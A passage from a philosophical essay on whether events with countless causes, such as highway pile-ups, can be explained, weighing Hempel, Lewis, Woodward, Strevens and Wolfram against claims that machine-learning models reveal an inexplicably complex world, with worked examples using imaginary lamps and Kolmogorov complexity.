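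Her example of a bomb, which she takes from the physicist Richard Feynman, is harder for a determinist to deal with. The bomb is wired to a Geiger counter beside some radioactive material, and it explodes if the counter reaches a certain reading. On the standard interpretations of quantum mechanics, nothing determines in advance whether the counter will reach it. If the bomb does go off, it does so because the counter reached that reading, and it would not have exploded otherwise. Nobody can say why the atoms decayed at that moment and not an hour later, but the explosion still has a cause and an explanation, even though nothing determined it.

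### Whether accurate predictions can establish determinism

Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, gives a reason to doubt that models' success in predicting accidents is evidence for Weinberger's determinism. She compares deterministic systems of a kind common in science with stochastic processes, which describe events in terms of chance. For many such systems, some stochastic process gives the same predictions, and for every stochastic process, some deterministic system does.

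Suppose that an observer of the doubling rule sees only whether each value is above one half (H) or below it (T). Starting from 0.2, the record begins T H H T H H H T T H. If someone picks the starting angle at random, the record has the same probabilities as a series of fair coin flips, so each possible string of ten letters has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The probabilities match because each new letter gives one more binary digit of the starting angle (measured as a fraction of a quarter turn), and the binary digits of a random number behave like coin flips. An observer with only the letters cannot tell whether they come from a strict rule or from pure chance.

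With better instruments she could tell them apart, since 0.2 is always followed by 0.64. The philosopher John Winnie argued on such grounds that the deterministic description is preferable. Werndl replies in *Evidence for the Deterministic or the Indeterministic Description?* that his argument works if there is no limit, even in principle, to how accurately people can observe, but not for the observations they can actually make. The evidence might still favour one description indirectly, as Werndl discusses in *On choosing between deterministic and indeterministic models*. For example, the success of Newton's mechanics with other pieces of metal might favour a deterministic description of a tossed coin.

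Stable totals are no better as evidence, because pure chance produces them too. Pardo-Guerra describes how the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quételet, writing in 1835, found a "terrifying regularity" in the numbers of crimes and suicides from year to year, and took it as a sign of forces beneath the apparent freedom of individuals. But in a million fair coin flips, the number of heads will fall between 498,500 and 501,500 about 997 times in 1,000. The total is highly predictable even if nothing determines the individual flips.

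A learned model's accuracy also doesn't show whether the events it predicts are determined. If the loan network gives an applicant a 20 percent risk of default, the outcome may involve real chance, or unrecorded differences between applicants may determine every case (either would count as noise). The network would be equally accurate either way. So even if DeepMetab, Weinberger's imaginary model of the body, predicted superbly, that would not show that metabolism is deterministic. Weinberger assumes determinism rather than inferring it from the model's success, and he allows in a footnote that free will "throws some kinks into this".

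His view would lose little if he dropped the claim that accidents are determinate. The claim shows that he is not blaming their inexplicability on chance, but an accident whose many causes were also chancy would be no easier to explain. His view requires the causes to be numerous and interdependent, whether or not they guarantee their effects.

### Whether a learned model is a demon

Machine learning, like Laplace's demon, turns large amounts of data into predictions. Sanja Srećković, Andrea Berber and Nenad Filipović make this comparison in a paper about an "automated Laplacean demon". They argue that machine learning is unsuitable for explanation because of its opacity and what they call theory-agnostic modelling. As Boge and colleagues summarise the latter argument, a traditional statistical model includes theoretical assumptions that may support a causal reading, but a learned model usually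 treats the mechanism behind the data as unknown.

They acknowledge that their demon, unlike Laplace's, picks up correlations in data instead of starting from the laws of nature, and that people can see some of its workings. They contrast it with a clairvoyant, who predicts by something like magic. People have a reason to trust the demon's predictions even without an explanation, because the predictions come from a sound method that scientists designed. Hooker and Hooker (2018), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, call a prediction without an interpreted model behind it "naked prediction", and ask why science should not settle for that. Srećković and her colleagues imagine two futures, with different degrees of automation, and ask whether scientists would still look for explanations. They think many would, because explanations also provide understanding, help people cope with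 complexity and satisfy curiosity. They expect science to divide into research that only predicts and research that still tries to explain.

This is a good way to ask what explanations are worth, but it leaves out most of what made Laplace's demon powerful. The original demon knows the laws and the complete state of the world, so it can calculate what would have happened if that state had been different. For example, it could work out how many asthmatic patients with pneumonia would die if all of them received ordinary care, by changing the treatment in its description of the world. The networks trained on the hospital records could not do this. DeepMetab's users ask it "What if?" questions, which a model can get wrong even if it is accurate on past patterns of care.

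The claim that machine learning is unsuitable for explanation is also too broad. The readable pneumonia model of 2015 was theory-agnostic too, since nobody built an account of the disease into it. People could read the model and see that the asthma pattern needed explaining, even though the model did not contain the explanation.

Opacity may also have little to do with how complex the phenomenon is. In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke argue that in particle physics the opacity of simulations comes from complexity, whereas the opacity of deep learning comes from the method. They regard both kinds of opacity as contingent and think physicists can partly overcome them. That fits Rudin's side of the dispute better than Weinberger's, although understanding a network is not the same as having a readable model that is equally accurate.

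### Comte's regularities and the limits of social prediction

The sociologist Pardo-Guerra thinks Laplace's demon is the wrong comparison. He argues that enthusiasts for machine learning in the social sciences confuse Laplace's ambition with that of Auguste Comte, the nineteenth-century French philosopher who coined the word "sociology". Comte gave up the search for the inner causes of events and wanted to find constant relations of "succession and similitude", meaning which things follow which and which resemble each other. Pardo-Guerra says that machine learning produces such relations. If a model predicts incarceration rates from the characteristics of neighbourhoods, it describes a regularity, and the researcher reads a force into it. Comte would not have been satisfied either, because he wanted a theory to organise the regularities, and he thought Quételet's statistics lacked one.

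Pardo-Guerra gives three reasons why more data and computing power won't turn such models into social demons:

- **Social categories are unstable.** People change in response to how others classify them, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called the looping effect. Categories also differ between places: a British census codes race and ethnicity differently from an American one.
- **Data depend on their circumstances for their meaning.** Before a model can learn, somebody has to decide what counts as a correct label, and the training then takes those judgements as its standard. A billion social media posts are no clearer about how they came to be written than a thousand.
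- **Knowledge is more than information.** A program that printed random text for long enough would eventually produce a revolutionary paper, but readers would be unlikely to recognise it as one. It takes a community with shared knowledge to give a pattern its significance.

His distinction between regularities and causes holds for most models trained on records, and the asthma case shows why it matters. But whether a model supports causal conclusions depends on the data as well as the method. If researchers assigned a treatment at random and trained a network on the results, they could learn something about the treatment's effect by comparing the network's predictions for treated and untreated patients, however opaque the network was.

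The three limits also restrict different things. Unstable categories limit prediction itself, because a model trained on last year's behaviour may fail when people change, though retraining can help if they change slowly enough. The points about meaning and knowledge mainly concern what people can conclude from a prediction. For example, a model could forecast unemployment accurately while economists disagreed about what "unemployment" ought to mean. The looping effect has no counterpart in much of natural science, since classifying a protein doesn't change how it folds.

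Where people do react to predictions, forecasts can fail for reasons that are easy to explain. Suppose a bank announces that a single missed payment will count heavily against an applicant. People who are short of money start borrowing from relatives to pay on time. Missed payments then stop being a good sign of who will default, and the bank's model becomes less accurate.

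## How one event with countless causes can be explained

In his Aeon essay, *Our world is a black box*, Weinberger describes a highway pile-up in which one car escapes with a bent fender while another bursts into flames. He writes that the laws of physics hold throughout, but so many factors are involved that nobody can predict the next pile-up or explain the details of this one. A pile-up does have a huge number of causes. Whether that rules out a specific explanation depends on what an explanation has to contain, and philosophers of science disagree about this.

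### Explanation as derivation from laws

The philosopher Carl Hempel set the most demanding standard. On his deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means having to do with laws), an explanation is an argument of this form:

L₁, L₂, … (laws of nature)

C₁, C₂, … (particular facts)

Therefore E (the event happened)

The premises of a deductive explanation must be true, they must guarantee the conclusion, and each must be necessary to reach it. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, gives deductive prediction the same structure, so someone can use the same premises to predict an event beforehand or explain it afterwards.

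Weinberger's falling coin comes close to meeting this standard. The Leaning Tower of Pisa is about 56 metres high, so with gravity alone a coin would take √(2h/g), or 3.4 seconds, to reach the ground. Air resistance slows it a good deal. If a tumbling coin can't fall faster than v = 11 metres per second, the time is

t = (v/g) · arcosh(e^(gh/v²)) ≈ 5.9 seconds

where arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. Weinberger's distant stars would make no visible difference to this figure. Even the nearest star system pulls on the coin with less than one ten-trillionth of the force of the Earth's gravity.

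Nobody can write such an argument for the fireball, because the premises would have to cover the grip of every tyre, the driver's reactions, the way the metal folded around the fuel tank and whatever made the spark. So if Hempel's model sets the minimum for an explanation, Weinberger is right about the pile-up. But nearly every ordinary explanation also fails to meet that standard, so it is probably the wrong one. Lewis (1986), in *Causal Explanation*, invites readers to choose an event they think they understand and write out a full argument of Hempel's kind. He says that usually the most anyone can do is claim that some such argument exists.

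Michael Scriven raised a different objection in 1959, using the example of paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis. He argued that a doctor who learns that a patient with paresis had syphilis can explain the illness, although she could not have predicted it. Most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis, so the sensible prediction would have been that this patient would not get it either.

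Hempel rejected this, replying that by the same reasoning one could explain why someone won a sweepstake by pointing out that he had bought a ticket. Hempel also had a model for statistical cases, and Wesley Salmon's history of the subject, *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, dates the first real theory of that sort to Hempel's work in 1962. But as Lewis points out, Hempel's treatment can't explain improbable events, so it doesn't help with paresis. It wouldn't help with a car fire either, since most cars that follow too closely never burn.

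### Giving part of a very long story

Peter Railton kept the derivations but no longer required anyone to produce one in full. As Lewis describes the proposal, every event has an enormous "ideal text" made of arguments from laws, with the conclusion of one argument serving as a premise of another. If the event was a matter of chance, the text includes a derivation of its probability, however low, and a note that it happened. Nobody could ever write out such a text, but people explain an event by conveying some of the information in it.

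Lewis's own thesis is that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history", which doesn't require a derivation. His main example is a car crash. The icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver, the blind corner and the approaching car all helped to cause it, and each of these had causes of its own. The causal chains also have no gaps. The corner and the oncoming car caused a swerve. The swerve, the tyre and the ice caused a skid, which caused the drunk driver to brake and make matters worse. These are only a few stages of the final second. Lewis writes that the only question about the causal histories of real events is whether they are "infinite or merely enormous".

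So Lewis agrees with Weinberger about the number of causes but still thinks that people can explain crashes. In his view, having so many causes means only that every explanation is partial. Hempel had compared a statement that leaves the laws and conditions indefinite to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere. In that comparison, you find the treasure all at once or not at all. Lewis answers that a shipwreck has scattered the treasure across the sea floor. Nobody will find all of it, but each coin is worth having and gives a clue to where others may be.

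Information about a causal history can be useful without naming a cause. An investigator might describe the overall structure of the pile-up by saying that each car that stopped left the next one less room. She might also rule out a cause by saying that nobody had tampered with the brakes. Lewis even defends the doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", since this at least excludes the possibility that opium does nothing and the merchants secretly give every patient another drug.

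Lewis's account makes explaining too easy. He counts the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's grandmother as parts of the crash's causal history, so mentioning either one gives explanatory information. He thinks good explanatory information meets the same standards as good information about anything else, such as Melbourne's trams. It is true, there is enough of it, and it concerns what the listener wants to know. That seems right, but it doesn't show that what the listener wants will be short enough to count as a specific explanation.

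### Why this car rather than that one

One way to get a shorter answer is to ask a narrower question. Lewis asks why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, and answers that Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good philosophy, cool weather and plenty of trains was also a cause of the visit, but it would equally have been a cause if he had gone to one of the other cities. The answer to a "rather than" question includes only causes of the actual event that would not have been causes of the alternative.

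Weinberger's pile-up invites a comparison between two real cars. Peter Lipton proposed a rule for such comparisons, which is to find a cause of one outcome that has no counterpart in the other case. Here are some invented figures for two equally heavy cars that run into stopped traffic:

| | Grey car (bent fender) | Blue car (fire) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed before braking | 25 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Driver's reaction time | 1 s | 1 s |
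| Slowing on the wet road | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Distance to the stopped traffic when it came into view | 85 m | 45 m |
| Speed at impact | 5 m/s | 20.6 m/s |

The last row comes from the formula

v² = u² − 2a(d − ur)

where u is the speed before braking, r the reaction time, a the rate of slowing and d the distance. The fog, the wet road and the petrol in the tank were causes of both crashes, so they drop out of the comparison. What remains is 40 metres of road. Because of it, the blue car hit the traffic with 17 times as much energy as the grey one.

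The same idea settles much of the argument about paresis. Suppose Smith has paresis, Jones never had syphilis, and Brown had untreated syphilis, as Smith did, but didn't develop paresis. Syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, but not why Smith rather than Brown has it. Scriven's example is convincing when we compare Smith with Jones, and Hempel's reply is convincing when we compare him with Brown.

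Changing the comparison can also change the answer. If a green car had the same 45 metres but didn't burn, the distance doesn't explain why the blue car did. The relevant difference might instead be the blue car's worn fuel line. One fire can therefore have several short explanations, each correct for a different question.

The example is too simple, because the two cars differ in only one respect that matters. Real cars differ in hundreds of ways. Most of these, such as the colour of the paint, are irrelevant, but an investigator needs some way to tell which ones matter.

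### Leaving out what made no difference

James Woodward's test in *Making Things Happen* (2003) relies on interventions. An intervention is a change to one factor that can affect the outcome only through that factor. X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability. Moving the blue car 40 metres back would have changed the crash, but repainting it would not have. Woodward thinks a good explanation lets people work out what would have happened if things had been different, and the formula above does this. If the blue car had been travelling at 20 metres per second, it would have hit the traffic at about 12 metres per second instead of 20.6. Speed therefore helps explain how hard the blue car crashed, but not why the blue car burned rather than the grey one.

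This fits Weinberger's remark that explanations are the means by which people exercise control, since someone who knows what an intervention would change knows what to do. But the test still leaves a long list of causes, because it counts anything that would have altered the result at all. For the exact duration of the coin's fall, that includes the pigeons. Someone still has to decide which causes are worth mentioning. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) observes that Woodward's school keeps such practical considerations out of its account, even though the school motivates that account by appealing to the usefulness of causal information.

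In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens gives a procedure for shortening the list. He starts with a causal model detailed enough to entail the event, then removes each detail, or makes it vaguer, as long as the model still entails the event. The details that remain are the ones that made a difference. Suppose that the blue car's fuel line breaks, and the car burns, in any impact above 50 kilometres per hour. Then the exact distance, 45 metres, can be replaced with "under about 68 metres", because any such distance would have led to a fire at that speed and on that road. The radio and the pull of the stars can be removed altogether. Strevens also requires the shortened model to describe a single kind of causal process, which rules out shortening it further to "there was either too little room to brake or a bomb in the boot".

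Stephen Yablo reached a similar conclusion about detail in 1992. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle. Yablo says the pigeon pecked because the triangle was red, not because it was scarlet, since it would have pecked at any other shade of red. A cause should be specific enough to bring about its effect and no more specific. "The blue car hit the traffic at 74.2 kilometres per hour" is too specific to explain the fire, "the blue car was moving" is too general, and "it hit the traffic hard enough to break the fuel line" is about right.

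Despite their disagreements, Woodward, Strevens and Yablo together show why an event with a long causal history can have a short explanation. In the invented case, the fog, the driver's reactions and the state of the road affect the fire only through the speed at impact, so anyone who knows that speed can ignore most of what led to it.

### When nothing can be left out

Strevens's procedure shortens an account only if some details can be removed, and sometimes few can. But an event with many small causes can still have a short explanation. Suppose that a hundred adverse circumstances each add one point to a car's danger and that a car burns if it reaches 50 points. The blue car had 63. No single circumstance made the difference, because without any one of them the car would have had 62. "Far more went wrong than the car could withstand" is a short and true explanation of the fire, and it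 also explains why a car with 31 points escaped.

Explaining an event gets harder if the effect of each factor depends on the others. Suppose braking hard saves a car unless a lorry is close behind. If there is a lorry, swerving saves the car unless the next lane is icy, and ice matters only if the tyres are worn. With 20 such yes-or-no circumstances, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, and braking hard is good in some and disastrous in others. Weinberger has something like this in mind when he writes that the lucky car had to overcome "so many ifs, ands and ors" that its escape doesn't reduce to a rule anyone could express or neatly apply to another situation.

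However, explaining what happened to one car does not require a rule for every situation. The full rule might run to thousands of pages, but the blue car's case takes a single line: the driver braked hard with a lorry close behind. This is enough if changing the other 18 circumstances, with those two held fixed, would not have saved the car. Weinberger also compares learned models to murder mysteries, in which the clues indicate the killer only when taken together and cannot help with future murders. That comparison rather counts against him, because the detective has explained the murder by the end of the book even though the solution applies to no other case.

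A specific explanation fails if nearly all 20 circumstances mattered in the blue car's actual situation. The answer to "Why did it burn?" then has nearly 20 parts, and leaving out any of them makes it wrong. Weinberger's arthritis example would be such a case if its fifty-odd factors are causes and none is redundant.

The coin also shows how selection can fail. It is easy to explain why the coin took about six seconds to fall, but hard to explain why it landed heads. It tumbled for 56 metres, so a slightly different flick of the thumb or a breath of air from a pigeon's wing could have changed the result. Thousands of tiny disturbances made a difference by Woodward's test, and Strevens's procedure can't remove them. The question "Why heads rather than tails?" therefore has thousands of correct answers, and hardly any of them is better than the rest. If the result was pure chance, Lewis thinks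 the question has no answer, because the history before the landing would have been the same if the coin had landed tails. He would still accept an answer to "Why heads?", which drops the comparison with tails. One such answer is who dropped the coin.

### Hayek's explanation of the principle

In "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964), the economist Friedrich Hayek wrote that when people can't explain the details of a particular case, they can still give an "explanation of the principle", which shows how a kind of pattern arises. His example is natural selection. Biologists can't use the theory to predict which species will evolve, but it rules some things out, and they would give it up if horses suddenly began to bear foals with wings. An explanation of this kind for pile-ups might be that when drivers leave less room than they need to stop, one sudden stop spreads backwards through the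 traffic, and small differences in distance produce large differences in damage. This explanation leaves out the blue car, but a highway authority could use it to set speed limits in fog.

Hayek thought that people often have to settle for this. In *Lesser degrees of explanation*, Scheall says the main reason is the data problem, meaning that it is hopeless to try to collect enough data to fill in the models. He argues that Hayek's position also implies a separate problem with the theories themselves. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek said that the measurable aspects of events are necessarily limited in economics, unlike in the physical sciences. But he did not think the difficulty was confined to human affairs. According to Scheall, Hayek also counted geology, evolutionary biology and the formation of stars as complex.

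Hayek also regarded explanation and prediction as two aspects of the same thing, and Scriven's objection applies again. A lack of data beforehand prevents a prediction, but events leave evidence behind. After a pile-up, investigators have skid marks, dashboard recordings and the wreck, so they may be able to explain a fire that nobody had the data to predict. Hayek's limit on prediction is therefore too strict as a limit on explanation.

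Looking backwards has its own risk, since an investigator who searches a wreck long enough will always find something to blame. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, which Weinberger recommends, Douglas (2009) proposes a safeguard: judging explanations by their ability to generate new, testable predictions. If too little room explains the blue car's fire, other cars with equally little room should show heavy damage to the front. Investigators can check this even though nobody could have predicted the fire.

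### What a weather network explains

Weather forecasting shows that plenty of data can solve the problem of prediction without bringing us closer to an explanation. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, discusses neural networks that Weyn and colleagues trained in 2021. The networks predict four quantities, including the temperature two metres above the ground, on a grid covering the globe. Their inputs are the weather at two earlier moments, sunlight and the shape of the land. The researchers used almost no scientific knowledge about weather to build them. The combined predictions of 32 networks were only slightly worse than those of a leading European forecasting model, and later networks have outperformed traditional models.

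Suppose that such a network correctly predicts a thunderstorm. Beisbart writes out its prediction as an argument:

1. At the earlier time, the measured quantities had the values x.
2. The later quantities depend on the earlier ones as the network's function f specifies.
3. Therefore, at the later time, the quantities have the values y.

This looks like one of Hempel's derivations, but step 2 is not a known law of nature. In conventional simulations, by contrast, programmers put in the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids, so scientists know that the simulation contains laws even if nobody can follow every step. A network may contain laws, causes or a mechanism, but people who have only trained and run it can't tell. It also doesn't clearly meet a further standard, that explanations use the same pattern of argument for many different phenomena. It predicts only the weather,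 whereas the Navier–Stokes equations apply to all sorts of fluids.

Most philosophers think a description can be accurate without being an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* illustrates why with the example of a bird guide, which can describe a species perfectly accurately without explaining anything a biologist would want to know about it.

Lewis's standard is much easier to meet. The earlier temperatures are among the causes of the later ones, so someone who trusts the network learns that the earlier weather included conditions that led to the storm. That is information about the storm's causal history, but it explains about as little as saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep.

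Meeting Woodward's standard requires running a model more than once. In a study Beisbart discusses, Knüsel and Baumberger trained a random forest on climate data and ran it once with the human influence on the Earth's energy balance and once without. The observed warming appeared only with the human influence, which suggests that this was one of its causes. Beisbart accepts that researchers can discover causes in this way, with neural networks too. But the method can mislead them if the factor they change is correlated with another cause the model leaves out. To rule that out, they must already know a lot about the correct explanation.

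The network is furthest from meeting Strevens and Yablo's requirement that an explanation leave out whatever made no difference. Beisbart points out that the network's output is a list of numbers in which the thunderstorm appears as a pattern, and that many other lists would also contain a thunderstorm. Most of the detail in the prediction is therefore irrelevant to why there was a storm.

Beisbart considers one network that does seem to contain an explanation. Lemos and colleagues trained it on the orbits of the planets and then recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because they had already built Newton's second and third laws into the network's design and knew which parts of it stood for forces.

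Even if a network contains an explanation, Beisbart thinks a scientist understands the storm only if she knows what the explanation is, has good reason to accept it and can use it to work out what would happen in slightly different conditions. Someone might object that she can run the network again with different inputs. He answers that any understanding would then belong to the scientist and the computer together, not to her alone. This is not very persuasive, given how much ordinary science people do with computers. His better answer is that the network may contain no explanation for them to use.

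The storm can still be explained. Lewis writes that the laws about storms may be too complicated to discover, but that people know a great deal about the causal processes that commonly go on in them. A meteorologist who couldn't interpret any of the network's weights might still explain the storm by pointing to warm, moist air that rose ahead of a cold front.

### Accurate enough for the task

Weinberger calls explanations "never complete, and always approximate", a view close to Lewis's. He asks only that they be accurate enough for their task, so he can't conclude that the pile-up is inexplicable just because it has countless causes. To show that it is inexplicable, he would have to identify a task for which no manageable explanation is accurate enough.

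Many of the accidents Weinberger describes can be explained, even though they have countless causes. He says people have learned to ask for explanations only where they are possible, so they ask why a toilet won't flush but not why each sparrow falls. But he also says they have no incentive to explain most accidents, which is a different reason for not asking. A biologist who cared about a particular sparrow could often find out why it died. Weinberger notes that the question of responsibility is harder to avoid when cars collide. An insurer asking why the blue car in his pile-up fared worse than the grey one would not need to consider the pull of the stars.

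He has a better reply in the Aeon essay, where he suggests that the accuracy people can achieve "silently shapes what we accept as our needs". If so, explanations seem good enough mainly because people have stopped asking for what they can't have. This is probably partly right, since hardly anyone on an autumn walk asks why each leaf landed where it did.

But people don't always adjust their needs in this way. Suppose a woman wants to know why her mother got lung cancer and her aunt, who smoked just as much, did not. Smoking would explain the difference between her mother and someone who never smoked, but not the difference between the sisters. Her question is legitimate, and if dozens of interacting factors made the difference, it may have no short answer. Weinberger's view depends on cases like this. Still, even if the causes weren't too entangled to explain, her doctor might have no answer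 because nobody recorded the relevant facts or because the difference was partly luck.

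## What irreducible causal complexity could mean

On the world-complexity view, many events are as hard to explain as the difference between the two sisters might be. But people can mean at least four things when they call a phenomenon irreducibly complex:

1. It has a great many causes.
2. Its causes interact strongly, so the effect of each one depends on the others.
3. No short rule connects the causes to the outcome.
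4. There is no quicker way to find out the result than to let the process run.

The first is too common to be much use, since every car crash has countless causes, yet many crashes have short explanations. The other three are more serious obstacles, but they don't all prevent the same things, and some would also prevent a learned model from working.

"No short rule" needs a precise meaning, because almost any rule looks short in a language designed for it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function g, written K(g), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it:

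K(g) = min { length of p : U(p, x) = g(x) for every input x }

Here U is a universal computer, one that can run any program. Single objects have a Kolmogorov complexity too. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, gives the example of the pattern 000101 repeated a million times. The full string takes six million bits, but a program that prints it needs only the pattern and the number of repetitions. Switching programming languages changes K by no more than the length of a program that translates between the two, which matters little for long objects.

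### Three lamps with twenty switches

Three imaginary lamps each have 20 on/off switches, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. The staircase lamp is lit when an odd number of switches are on, like a stairwell light with a switch on every landing. For the coin-toss lamp, an electrician tossed a coin for each combination to decide whether the lamp would be lit. In the adding lamp, each switch that is on adds its own fixed amount of brightness, between 3 and 7 units.

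| | Staircase lamp | Coin-toss lamp | Adding lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of causes | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Interaction among causes | As strong as possible | Strong | None |
| Short rule | Yes | Almost certainly not | Yes |
| Short explanation of a single case | Yes, but not by listing switches | Usually not | Depends on the comparison |
| Prediction of unseen cases | Yes, with the right kind of learner | No | Yes |

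In the staircase lamp, every switch matters in every case, because flipping any one of them turns the light on or off. Yet no single switch correlates with whether the lamp is lit. Switch 7, for example, is on in 524,288 combinations, and the lamp is lit in exactly half of them. Even someone who knew the positions of 19 of the 20 switches could only guess whether the lamp was lit.

The rule still fits in one sentence, but some kinds of readable model can't express it briefly. A decision tree must check all 20 switches along every branch, so it needs 1,048,576 end points. A points table, which adds up a score for each switch and compares the total with a threshold, can't express it at all. Someone who tried only trees and points tables would wrongly conclude that this lamp was too complex for any readable model.

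An explanation of why the staircase lamp is lit has to list all 20 switches if it treats them individually. But "an odd number of switches are on" is short and true, and it leaves out everything that made no difference. If the lamp was dark a minute ago and somebody has since flipped switch 7, that flip explains why it came on.

Whether a program can learn the rule depends on the assumptions built into it. A program that copies the outcome of the most similar recorded case will always be wrong when that case differs in one switch. Another program could test every rule of the form "the lamp is lit when an odd number of *these* switches are on", one for each possible set of switches. There are about a million such rules, and each random case eliminates about half of the remaining wrong ones. After 30 cases, the chance that any wrong rule survives is below 1 in 1,000. Wolfram argues in *Can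 AI Solve Science?* that every learning program has such assumptions. When he trained small neural networks on part of a wave, the way they continued it reflected the formula inside their units rather than the wave.

The adding lamp is the easiest to learn. Twenty cases, each with a single switch on, show how much each switch adds, which is enough to work out the other 1,048,556 combinations exactly. Its causes don't interact, so each has a definate share in the result, unlike the switches in the staircase lamp. But if 12 switches are on and the brightness is 61, a full explanation has 12 small parts. Explaining why this lamp is brighter than an identical one with three of those switches off takes only three. Polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants, have the same form.

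### A world without regularity, and a world with a little

The coin-toss lamp is the only one of the three without a short rule. Its table has n = 1,048,576 one-bit entries, so there are 2ⁿ possible tables. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs are more than 20 bits shorter than the table, so fewer than one table in a million can be produced by such a program. Chaitin uses this kind of counting to show that the great majority of long bit strings have no description much shorter than themselves.

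Most of its single cases don't have short explanations either. The car that burned in the earlier example had one because the driver had braked hard with a lorry close behind, and changing the other 18 circumstances would have made no difference. For the coin-toss lamp, the average number of ways to pick j switches that make no difference in a given case, however anyone sets them, is

C(20, j) / 2^(2ʲ − 1)

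where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j switches out of 20. With three switches this comes to about 9, and with four to about 0.15. An explanation can therefore usually leave out three switches, but it still has to name the other 17.

This looks like the sort of world Weinberger has in mind, but no learned model could predict it. Likewise, no model could predict arthritis if every combination of factors had its own arbitrary outcome. A network could memorise the combinations it was trained on, but would be right only about half the time on the rest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite studies with a similar finding, that real networks may memorise randomised data but never learn to generalise from it.

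If DeepMetab works, metabolism can't be a coin-toss lamp, but it could still be something in between. Suppose that only 13 of the 20 switches are connected to anything, and that the electrician tossed a coin for each of the 8,192 combinations of those 13. Records of 100,000 random cases would cover fewer than 10 percent of the combinations of all 20 switches, but they would almost certainly include every combination of the 13 connected switches, about 12 times each on average. A program could identify those 13 by checking the 77,520 possible sets for contradictions, and then predict the unseen cases perfectly.

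Yet the rule can't be much shorter than 8,192 bits, and an explanation of a single case usually has to name ten or eleven switches. This thirteen-switch lamp shows that the world-complexity view is coherent, because a world can be regular enough for a machine to learn and still too irregular for a person to summarise. Only evidence about metabolism can show whether metabolism works this way.

### When there is no shortcut

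None of these lamps is complex in the fourth sense, because anyone with the rule or the table can get the answer in a moment. Wolfram's standard example of what he calls computational irreducibility is rule 30, which governs a row of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell comes on if exactly one of these statements was true at the step before:

- Its left neighbour was on.
- The cell itself or its right neighbour was on (or both were).

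If the row starts with a single cell on, rule 30 takes that cell through the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and onward without any obvious pattern. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram argues that nobody can "outrun" such a rule, and that the only way to find out what it will do is to trace each step. His argument rests on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that rule 30, a hurricane and a human brain all do equally sophisticated computations. The principle is a broad hypothesis about nature, and he has not derived it for rule 30 in particular.

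A program of a few lines can produce the first million values of Rule 30's central cell, so their Kolmogorov complexity is very low, but working through the rule directly takes about 500 billion updates of single cells. The coin-toss lamp is the reverse, with an enormous description in which looking up an entry takes no time. *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (Dehghani, 2025) distinguishes the length of a compressed description from the effort it takes to unfold it, which it calls logical depth. It also distinguishes true randomness from apparent randomness, in which data look unpredictable but have a short description. The record that looked like a series of coin flips but came from a chaotic rule is an example of apparent randomness.

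A process without shortcuts can still be explained one step at a time. In rule 30, a given cell is on because of the values of three cells one step earlier. But if Wolfram is right, there is no short explanation of how the starting state, a million steps earlier, led to that cell being on.

Weinberger applies Wolfram's idea to machine learning in KMWorld's *AI's new type of knowledge*, writing that it "assumes computational irreducibility" because the program discovers the rules in the data and people don't need to know them beforehand. But not knowing the rules is different from having no shortcut to predicting what they produce, since people know rule 30 completely and still have to run it to see the result.

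A learned model usually needs a shortcut to work. A trained network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each prediction, so it can't follow a process that takes vastly more steps than that if none of them can be skipped. Wolfram therefore regards irreducibility as a limit on AI as much as on people. He tested this by training a network of about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples of another system of cells. The network was given the first half of each example and had to predict the second. It predicted simple behaviour well, but when the behaviour was complicated it was often vaguely right and wrong about the details. Towards the end of training, it seemed unlikely to get much better at these cases.

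Wolfram also says that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that someone can predict with limited effort. Science has mostly studied these. A network that forecasts next week's weather in a few minutes must have found such a pocket, so its success is evidence against irreducibility in the quantities it forecasts. But a machine can find a pocket whose description is still far too long for a person to understand. In the column, Weinberger describes patterns that intersect and compound until nobody can understand them, which fits the thirteen-switch lamp much better than it fits rule 30.

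### A theorem about simple explanations

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, offers what looks like a proof that complex models resist explanation. Rao treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs. An explanation is another function g, with the same kinds of input and output, that approximates f and that people can interpret. A function counts as simple if its Kolmogorov complexity is low. The central theorem is:

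If K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x

where c is a constant that depends only on the choice of universal computer. In words, any explanation much simpler than the model must get something wrong.

The proof is by contradiction. If g agreed with f on every input, they would be the same function, and the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) could then not be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption. The proof is valid, but the result follows from the definition of K alone and holds even without the constant c. The theorem isn't specific to neural networks, and it leaves most of the dispute open.

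One thing it doesn't address is the size of a network. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes the same outputs, which can be tiny even if the network is large. Take a network with 20 hidden units that compute max(0, s), max(0, s − 1) and so on up to max(0, s − 19), where s is the number of switches that are on. The output

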